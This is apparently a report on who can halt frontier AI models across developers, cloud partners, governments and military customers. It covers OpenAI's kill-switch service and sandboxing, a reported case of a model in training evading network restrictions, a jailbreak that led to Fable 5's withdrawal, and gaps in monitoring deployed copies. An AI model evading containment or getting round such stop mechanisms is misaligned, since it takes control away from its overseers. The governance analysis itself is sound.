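Suppose the committee decides that a model used in both ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot is too dangerous to keep running. It can require OpenAI to shut the model down in ChatGPT, withhold the next version from Microsoft, and use any right it has under its contract with Microsoft to stop the model in Copilot. If the contract contains no such right, OpenAI can only ask Microsoft to stop the model, which could keep running in Copilot after OpenAI has shut it down in ChatGPT.

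The rule about shareholders' interests bars OpenAI's directors from keeping a dangerous model running to protect the value of Microsoft's stake. But Microsoft is also a licensee, and a rule in OpenAI's corporate charter cannot remove Microsoft's rights under a separate contract. If OpenAI cut off something it had promised to supply, it might owe Microsoft damages even though its directors had acted properly.

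The committee would have the most influence before the contract is signed. Signing an agreement that gives another company a powerful model is an action by OpenAI that plausibly relates to safety, so the committee could refuse its approval until the agreement includes a right to stop the model. The memorandum does not require the committee to do this, and the company may argue that a distribution agreement is ordinary business. OpenAI announced its new agreement with Microsoft one day after the date of the memorandum, and neither document mentions a review by the committee.

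| Who | Before release | After release | Over a copy that Microsoft runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | Recommends, urgently if necessary | No stated power |
| OpenAI's chief executive | Decides | Can presumably order a halt | Can ask, or use a contractual right if there is one |
| Safety and Security Committee | Has an effective approval right and can halt the release | Can require safeguards, probably including a halt | Can give orders to OpenAI only |
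| California's attorney general | No role in individual releases | Can sue if OpenAI breaks the memorandum | No power under the memorandum |

### Reviews at each stage

By late 2026 OpenAI was reviewing models well before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment (use by OpenAI's own employees) and another before external deployment. The advisory group and the committee have roles in these reviews.

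During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from reaching other systems. Training environments for its most advanced models no longer connect to the live internet, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post. In internal deployment, employees can give the model access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages and its code. Isolation then protects much less, so OpenAI relies more on the model's behaviour and on real-time monitoring. For Astra, its most powerful model at the time, OpenAI added a mandatory test of that behaviour before wider internal use.

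OpenAI has stopped work under this approach. On September 20, a model in training got around misconfigured network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, ITHome reports. A halt that long is expensive, and it is better evidence than any policy text that the company takes its reviews seriously. But OpenAI owned the model, ran the computers and employed the people who had to stop, so it didn't need anyone else's consent.

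The same is true of the system OpenAI built to stop models quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that can halt a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job receives an identity number, and whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, Control Room marks its number as terminated and refuses all later requests. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because OpenAI uses stored copies of earlier answers to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

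Control Room covers OpenAI's research. OpenAI says the infrastructure that serves its customers is more centralised and already has its own means of taking models down. In principle, a partner could connect its copy to a similar system, so that its servers would regularly need OpenAI's permission to keep running the model. OpenAI would then have the technical ability to stop the copy, in addition to any right to do so. But the partner would have good reasons to object. A fault at OpenAI could shut down the partner's product, and a developer that also competes with the partner would be able to shut it down deliberately. A partner might accept the arrangement for a model that both companies consider very dangerous but refuse it for an ordinary one.

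The reviews could also miss a model that a partner receives through research rights. OpenAI's last review comes between internal and external deployment, but Microsoft's announced research rights cover some models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. Which review applies to such a model, and possibly whether any does, would depend on whether OpenAI treats giving Microsoft access as external deployment.

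### A company can rewrite its own policy

Even the company that adopts a safety policy can later weaken it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development of a model if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

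The argument for the change is serious. If a careful developer pauses alone while its competitors continue, the most powerful models will soon come from the companies that worried least, and the careful developer will have lost its income and influence. But the new condition makes the pledge much weaker, because leading developers are often only months apart and a company is most tempted to skip a safeguard when the race is close. Anthropic also measures its own lead and has an interest in the result.

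OpenAI also has an exception for competition, with tighter conditions. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Outsiders can at least partly check whether a competitor has released such a model, which is much easier than checking how far a developer leads its competitors.

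OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how much room a company has to interpret its own rules. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework because Astra was close to the threshold. OpenAI had also paused its largest planned training run of that kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI declared the model Critical for cybersecurity, apparently still under the 2025 version, and described the stronger safeguards it would need.

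This may well have satisfied the rule. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish the Critical standard in any particular document, and the new safeguards required substantial resources. Constantin reports that the additional monitoring alone used about 20% more computing power. But OpenAI wrote the rule, decided what would satisfy it and judged that it had complied. Four weeks later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run of this type. It was still working on the framework that would set this out.

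OpenAI also has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union and may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. A partner that promised to "follow OpenAI's safety policy" would need to know which policy the promise covered.

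### What a partner would have to agree to

A contract can require the partner to follow the developer's safety policy. If it refers to the policy "as amended from time to time", the developer can add duties or weaken the policy without the partner's consent. Under such a contract, a partner that chose Anthropic partly for its pause pledge would have had no ground for complaint when the policy changed in February 2026. If the contract instead attaches a copy of the policy, the old rules still apply to the partner even after the developer has found them inadequate.

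A partner could not carry out much of a policy like OpenAI's. Microsoft cannot appoint OpenAI's advisory group or run its training reviews. But it could agree to a narrower duty, such as shutting down its copy of a model within a fixed time after OpenAI's committee orders a halt. This would extend the committee's authority to Microsoft's servers without making Microsoft responsible for the rest of OpenAI's procedures.

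The partner may also have its own safety policy. If that policy covers models the partner hosts as well as those it trains, the partner can stop a dangerous model without waiting for the developer. But the two companies' policies can conflict over the same model, and then each company can stop only the copies it runs.

Past incidents suggest that missing authority is a common reason nobody stops a harmful system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. Two language models classified the incidents, so the exact proportions deserve some caution, and the study did not focus on partnerships between developers and cloud companies. But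 a partner's copy of a model can lack both the legal or institutional element and the technical one.

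## What happens when a model must be withdrawn from every platform at once?

On the night of June 12, 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all users, three days after releasing them. It did so because of a US government order, not because of its own safety policy or a contract with a cloud company. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from the two models, and Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. The shutdown is the clearest public test so far of whether a developer can stop a model that several other companies also sell.

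Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing software flaws before attackers find them. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went on general sale on June 9. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry began offering it that day, and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, added it to its Copilot programming assistant.

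### From Amazon's discovery to the shutdown

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in its first days on sale and found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes the contact sound more deliberate, reporting that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its researchers' report and that at least five other companies called as well.

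Amazon was in an unusual position because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, it sold Fable 5 from a copy it ran itself, and its own staff had found the flaw. It could presumably have restricted that copy on Thursday, but AWS did not mention any earlier restriction in its notice to customers the next evening. Jassy may not have expected such a drastic response, and he told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him. Whatever he intended, the government could order a stop on every platform, which Amazon had no known right to demand.

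Accounts of the next day differ. Digital Today, a Korean news site, cites a Politico report that the administration first asked Anthropic to take the models down voluntarily, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly took about 75 minutes to come to the phone. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no warning that the government regarded the export of Fable 5 as a threat to national security. Both accounts may be right, because the administration could have asked Anthropic to withdraw a faulty product without telling it that export controls were coming.

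An Anthropic source told Axios that the government telephoned the company at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. Both models were still running when that deadline passed. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The 90-minute deadline therefore came from the telephone call, and the written export order took effect immediately.

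Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order, which required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. He warned of civil and criminal penalties. The government applied a "deemed export" standard, which treats giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered a French engineer in San Francisco and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

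Anthropic cut off Americans, which by its own account the order did not require, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Selling through clouds makes such a check even harder. A Bedrock customer is usually a company whose staff and users may come from many countries, and AWS knows which customer is paying but probably not who is using the model. A cloud company might have vouched for a few customers, such as a defence contractor that had already checked its employees' citizenship, but Anthropic didn't have time to arrange this.

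Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., roughly four and a half hours after the written order and nine hours after the telephone call.

### Who switched off each copy

The government sent its order to Anthropic, and AWS acted because Anthropic asked it to. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of AWS's status notice, gives the time as 9:26 p.m. AWS told customers that it was revoking access for all users in all regions to support compliance with the directive, and that they could keep using other models "in full confidence". But the status page listed the incident under Northern Virginia, so a customer who followed updates only for a European region might have missed it.

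The notice does not give the time of Anthropic's request, so it is unclear how quickly AWS responded. If Anthropic asked only after the written order arrived, AWS took at most four and a half hours.

The directive is unpublished, as Perez notes, so outsiders cannot check whether it bound the cloud companies directly. AWS had good reasons to cooperate anyway, since serving foreign customers from its own copy of the model might have exposed it to penalties, and Amazon had first raised the alarm.

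Anthropic operates Claude itself on Foundry, so it could presumably stop Fable 5 there without Microsoft's help. Microsoft does not appear to have posted a notice there. On June 29, while both models were still off, Microsoft announced that Claude in Foundry was generally available (Virtualization Review, *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry*, 2026) and promoted the remaining Claude models.

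GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, told its customers more. On June 12, it added a note to its launch announcement saying that it had suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, and apologised (GitHub, 2026). GitHub had been introducing the model gradually, and administrators at business customers had to switch it on first, so some of those customers probably lost the model before using it.

Google's part is the least documented. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record Fable 5's launch on June 9 but no removal up to June 30, and Google does not seem to have announced one elsewhere. Fable 5 had evidently become unavailable on Google Cloud too, because Anthropic later listed Google Cloud among the services where it had to restore access.

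Companies further down the chain had little choice. APIYI (2026), which resells access to AI models, posted at 10:25 p.m., 59 minutes after AWS's notice, that it had paused Fable 5 because AWS had done so. APIYI is only one reseller, but its position was probably typical. It had no copy of the model, so it could not keep selling access once its supplier stopped. A stop can spread quickly this way as long as few organisations hold the weights.

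| Where customers used Fable 5 | Evidence of the shutdown | What customers heard | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | Users lost access by about 10 p.m. on June 12 | Public statement with an apology | July 1 |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS notice at 9:26 p.m. on June 12 | Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access | Partly working by 2:50 a.m. on July 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | Note dated June 12 | Apology and a link to Anthropic's statement | No date in the note |
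| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic's list of services to restore | No notice known | After June 30, exact time unclear |
| Google Cloud | Anthropic's list of services to restore | No notice known | After June 30, exact time unclear |

The notices from Anthropic, AWS and GitHub did not offer refunds. GitHub billed by use, so its customers presumably paid nothing for a model they could not call, but they had to pay for moving to another model and testing the results.

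The sellers lost revenue. Microsoft charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 on Foundry. A customer that sent 50 million tokens a day and received 10 million would have paid $1,000 a day, or $19,000 over the 19 days that the model was unavailable. Anthropic and Microsoft would have kept part of that if the customer switched to Opus 4.8. How Anthropic and its partners divided such losses depends on their contracts, which are secret.

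### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

The government cited national security, but Anthropic said the letter gave no details. Officials told the company in calls that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. The administration was also reportedly worried about unauthorised Chinese access (Nolan, 2026).

Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, describe a dispute over the earlier Mythos model. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations that would receive the model, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. The National Security Agency was reportedly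 pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale, so the jailbreak may have been only part of the reason for the order.

Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people ask when defending their own systems.

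An administration official gave a partial answer, telling Axios that no other model reached the bar set by Mythos. The same hole in the safeguards is more serious in a more capable model. Anthropic's comparison shows that Amazon's researchers got nothing special out of Fable 5, but it doesn't show how much a more determined attacker could have got by the same method.

Anthropic's reply depends on how it designed the safeguards. It had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a margin around the dangerous ones. Anthropic says the jailbreak got some requests in this margin past the classifiers, but none of the dangerous ones. Testers had also spent thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

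This is a good reply, and later tests supported it, but on Friday afternoon officials had no easy way to know how far the method could be extended. Anthropic was probably right that the government should have given it written evidence. It is less clear that Anthropic should have kept the model up while everyone checked. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access, "this would have never happened". That claim is convenient for the government's side, but a voluntary pause of two or three days would have harmed Anthropic much less than the 19-day one it got.

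### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but talks ended on Tuesday with the controls still in place. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to some US organisations, about 100 of them according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Restoring this version first was understandable because the government knew who those users were. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on July 1, with a promise to restore it on the three clouds "as quickly as possible".

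Bedrock restored access quickly, and Classmethod got a reply from Fable 5 there at 2:50 a.m. Eastern time on July 1, but the service had changed since June. AWS now listed the model in five regions, up from two, although Stockholm, one of the original two, was no longer listed. The route that sends requests to regions around the world failed every time Classmethod tried it. Bedrock's second entry point did not recognise the model, but Classmethod had not tested it in June, and it may never have offered Fable 5.

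The evidence for reopening comes mostly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic tested less capable models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and many of these models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write such code, even its small Haiku 4.5.

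Anthropic's new classifier still misses a small share of attempts to use the reported technique. If that share were 1% and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting past the classifier at least once. Anthropic says the model may reveal something in these rare cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Info-Tech therefore advised customers to test the restored model before relying on it again.

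Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the same department ordered the stop, tested the repair and lifted the order. Amazon helped review the evidence, but nothing in Anthropic's account indicates that any cloud company had a say in whether the repair was good enough.

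If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, blocking it on Fable 5 made the public only slightly safer, and the classifier can hardly be the whole reason the government changed its mind. Info-Tech calls a formal relationship with the government "the price of restoration". Anthropic committed to giving officials early access to its most powerful future models, telling them about significant jailbreaks, and providing computing power for government research. It presents these commitments as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, but they could also have been a condition of restoring the model.

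Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposes to score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

Such a scale might have helped in June, when Amazon, Anthropic and the government read the same report but disagreed about how serious it was. But Amazon's jailbreak would probably have scored low on the first question and higher on the third, since it took little more than asking the model to fix some code. The proposal does not yet explain how to combine such scores. It also doesn't specify who may stop a model when the score is high. Anthropic promises only that, in the most severe cases, it will begin "preliminary mitigations"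 as soon as someone confirms the severity.

### What Executive Order 14409 authorises

On June 2, ten days before the directive, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on the security of advanced AI. According to Info-Tech, the order asks leading developers to submit models for government review up to 30 days before release and gives agencies until July 2 to define the process. It also creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

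The executive order has no provision on who may halt a model. Perez quotes Section 3(c), under which nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development of new models. In *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, Hengesbaugh found the June 12 directive surprising because the executive order had concentrated on voluntary participation.

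Perez concludes that the order supplied no legal basis for the directive, which seems right. But section 3(c) only limits what that section authorises. It does not stop officials from using their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department relied on export controls. It is doubtful that those controls apply to a model that customers use over the internet. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers never meant for publicly accessible AI systems. Anthropic complied within hours, so no court had to decide the question before the shutdown.

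Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials nevertheless complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. The complaint is hard to understand as a legal one, because review under the order was voluntary and agencies had not yet defined the process when Fable 5 went on sale. A source close to Anthropic also told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection. Officials may have expected a company that took part in voluntary reviews to pause a model when they asked. If so, that expectation was another unwritten understanding, and Anthropic had taken the officials' silence before the launch as consent.

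### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released its next models, the GPT-5.6 family, under closer supervision. On June 26, the day the government allowed Mythos 5 back, OpenAI launched them as a preview for roughly 20 organisations, and the general release followed in July.

It is not entirely clear how much control officials had over the list. Info-Tech describes the 20 as partners that the government approved first, but also reports that OpenAI told the government about their participation at the administration's request. Officials held release authority over the preview if they approved each customer, but had only a chance to object if they just received the names. Two weeks after the Fable 5 shutdown, OpenAI would probably have treated an objection as a refusal.

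The scheme was formally voluntary. Perez traces it to an agreement OpenAI signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Sam Altman called the staggered release "reasonable" but "not optimal", and OpenAI said government-approved releases should not become the long-term default.

A small preview is much easier to stop than a general release. If someone finds a serious flaw while 20 known organisations have the model, the developer can call each of them and ask which of their staff are foreign nationals. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company had already cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos at the government's request, quickly and without affecting other customers. By June 12, Fable 5 was on general sale through several companies, and the only practical choice was to stop it for everyone.

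But officials who approve customers also decide which companies get a head start on their competitors, and a company they leave out may never learn why. Developers and officials may also disagree about what an approval allows. In the dispute over the Mythos list, Anthropic apparently thought it could add organisations and inform the government afterwards, while officials seem to have regarded the approved list as a limit.

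### Did OpenAI's September pause reach its partners' copies?

In September 2026, after a model in training got onto the internet, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. A model with tools can search the web, run code or operate other software as well as write text. OpenAI did not make clear whether the pause covered customers as well as its own staff, or whether it covered copies on partners' clouds.

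OpenAI probably meant its own research. A training run had caused the problem, and OpenAI's researchers also use tool-using models every day. Turning off tools for customers would have broken programming assistants at many companies at once, and OpenAI's partners would have had to explain this to their users, as AWS and GitHub did in June. The phrase "most capable models" could refer to models used in research or by customers, because it doesn't specify where they run.

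If OpenAI had wanted its partners to join the pause, they would have found it harder to carry out than the Fable 5 shutdown. When a model uses a tool, it writes a request, and the partner's or customer's software acts on it. The partner could reject any call that officially offers the model a tool and still allow ordinary text calls. But a customer could get around this by describing the tool in plain text and having its own software act on the reply, so the partner might have to take the whole model down to stop all tool use on its copy.

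## Can a developer stop a model that a military customer runs?

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from its commercial customers within hours of a government order. It could not have done the same with the copies of Claude that the US military runs on classified systems. Anthropic made this point in its defense in court, after the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) declared it a national security risk, partly because the company supposedly could switch Claude off during an operation.

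### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work, through intermediaries such as Palantir and Amazon. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

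The Pentagon accepted these two prohibitions for some time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In September 2025, the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two.

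Anthropic had different reasons for keeping the two restrictions. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where an error could kill American troops or civilians. Its concern about surveillance was that the law had not been written with AI in mind. An agency may be able to collect a lot of data about Americans lawfully, and a model can now search all of it at once, so a promise to stay within the law would not have settled that concern. Pentagon officials denied that the dispute was about weapons or surveillance. They said a private company could not dictate how the government used technology in war, according to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026).

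On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which shuts a company out of military contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later found these threats hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that Claude is a danger, while using the Act implies that it is essential. Either action would have taken away Anthropic's say over the terms on which it supplied the military.

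Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the changeover. The customer was ending the relationship but still meant to decide when the service stopped. Amodei had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

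### What Anthropic could do to a running copy

The Pentagon's written case for the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company felt that someone had crossed its red lines. In a sworn declaration on March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

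Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, replied three days later. Anthropic "has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working", he wrote in a declaration quoted in AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). His account of how a model reaches the military explains why:

- Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or to its main contractor.
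- Cloud providers and the Pentagon test it on prompts that resemble real work. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.
- The Pentagon decides whether to put the model into service.
- From then on the model stays as it is. Anthropic cannot send it an update, as a software company would, and has to train a whole new model, which goes through the same tests.

Anthropic also cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

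The government soon gave up the claim about a sudden shutdown. At a March hearing, its lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic loses control of Claude after deployment, as S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reported. He also conceded that the government had no evidence that Anthropic could update a model on Pentagon systems without permission, though an audit was under way. Michael's next declaration, dated March 24, discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government argued that real-time access was not its "true concern" and that Anthropic might "poison" a future model before delivering it.

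Most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic's executives, who had an interest in describing the company as powerless. But the Pentagon had access to the systems and a strong reason to contradict them, and it offered no evidence against their account. That makes the account fairly convincing for Claude Gov as the Pentagon was running it in 2026. We can infer less from it about other government customers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts without anyone at Anthropic intervening. The refusals continued until Anthropic, its partners and the government arranged a fix.

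Two conversations seem to have fed the Pentagon's suspicion. Michael says that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. He took this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington, denies that the company ever asked for this. Lin treated the remark as an offer to allow exceptions. Both readings are understandable, since exceptions by telephone would loosen Anthropic's ban but require an officer to ask the company for permission during an operation.

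In the other conversation, with a military software vendor, an unnamed Anthropic executive reportedly questioned how the military had used Claude in an operation. The court record doesn't specify the objection, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

Even under the telephone rule, the Pentagon could still have gone ahead. If nobody at Anthropic had answered, an officer could have broken the contract and used Claude anyway, and Anthropic would probably never have known.

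### Promises that Anthropic could not check

In defending itself, Anthropic also conceded that it cannot enforce its red lines on the military's systems. It told the appeals court that its usage policy is "just a contractual limitation" and that in practice it can influence Claude only before the Pentagon deploys it.

If an agency used Claude Gov to sort through the phone and location records of millions of Americans, Anthropic would not see the prompts. The contractor running the platform might notice, but it might not tell Anthropic, because the work would be classified and the contractor would want to keep its customer. Anthropic would presumably have to learn of it from a leak, then argue about what "mass surveillance" means while the model kept working. Anthropic could refuse to deliver the next Claude, which would hurt the Pentagon over time as the old model fell behind its competitors,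 but the old model could still search phone records.

This may explain why Anthropic fought so hard over two clauses. A company that could watch its model and switch it off might accept vague wording and deal with abuses as they came up. Anthropic could do neither after delivery, so it had to secure its limits beforehand, and the contract was its only means of doing so.

Faults in the model raise a less severe version of the same problem. If Anthropic found that Claude Gov invented details in intelligence summaries, it could warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement, but it would have to wait while others tested and approved the new model. The Pentagon would have good reason to stop using the faulty model, because bad intelligence can get its people killed. It has much less reason to stop when the harm falls on others, such as people whose records an agency is searching.

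### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to his staff that day, which the technology site The Information later published, Amodei attacked the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he called the layer "safety theater" and much of what the two had said about it "straight up lies". Amodei had just lost a large customer to a competitor and was writing to his employees, so the memo is not neutral evidence about the deal. Still, it is fair to ask what a safety layer could stop.

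The answer depends on where the layer runs. If every request passes through servers that OpenAI operates, OpenAI could block requests or cut the service off. The Pentagon would then have let OpenAI hold the same power that Michael's memo called an unacceptable threat in Anthropic's hands. If the layer runs inside the Pentagon's network, it may still block some requests by fixed rules, but OpenAI could change those rules only with the Pentagon's permission, which would leave OpenAI in much the same position as Anthropic.

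Security-cleared staff from the developer could help somewhat in either case, because they could see misuse that a company outside the classified network cannot. But unless the contract also lets them halt the system, they can only report the misuse to their employer. A right to end the contract after a breach is also useful, though it mainly affects future deliveries. It would remove a model the military already holds only if the contract also required deletion.

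The Pentagon's rules limit what any such layer can block. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. A developer that signs this and then blocks a lawful request would seem to be in breach, so its safeguards can block little beyond what the Pentagon considers unlawful. Anthropic objected that the law permits too much surveillance.

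### Continuity for the customer, or a stop for the developer

The Pentagon's fear of a supplier that can stop its product is reasonable, even though Anthropic was a poor example. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, made the argument well in a brief to the appeals court. According to the institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a supplier that can "withhold, alter, or condition access" to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. This argument does not depend on Anthropic's motives, so the finding that Anthropic was not a saboteur does not refute it.

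A military unit might use a model to translate intercepted messages about an attack expected that night. If the developer discovered a serious jailbreak among its commercial customers and shut down every copy it could reach, the unit would lose the translations when they mattered most. The developer might have acted responsibly on what it knew, because the operation is classified and it could not have known about the unit. An enemy who broke into the developer's network could also use a remote switch to disable the military's tools. And if people died because the model was stopped, voters could not punish the chief executive of Anthropic as they could a president.

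The argument for letting the developer stop the model starts from the two prohibited uses. A stop that only the customer can order does little good when the customer itself is breaking one of those prohibitions. Courts and Congress are supposed to restrain the government, but they are slow and may never hear about a classified programme. Unlike the Pentagon, the developer also sees how similar models fail for thousands of other customers, so it may discover a fault that the Pentagon's tests missed.

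The Pentagon has the stronger argument against letting a developer suddenly shut down a model in military use remotely. A developer that cannot see an operation will struggle to judge the harm of interrupting it, and letting it see everything would give a private company access to the military's most secret work. The developer has a stronger case for being able to learn about misuse and refuse further supply. These powers are less dangerous to soldiers because the copy they rely on keeps running, but they can still impose consequences for a prohibited use. Anthropic formally had the power to refuse further supply, but Hegseth threatened to take it away using the Defense Production Act.

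The Pentagon did not have to blacklist Anthropic over any of this. If it wanted a supplier with no restrictions, it could have ended the contract and bought from someone else, as Anthropic repeatedly acknowledged. The need for uninterrupted service is a good reason to avoid a supplier that can shut off its model, but it does less to justify punishing a supplier that has no such control.

### Two courts and two answers

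Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it in separate courts. The results so far seem to contradict each other.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| The risk it covers | That an adversary may sabotage a system, add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage, unwanted functions, theft of data, or attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a system |
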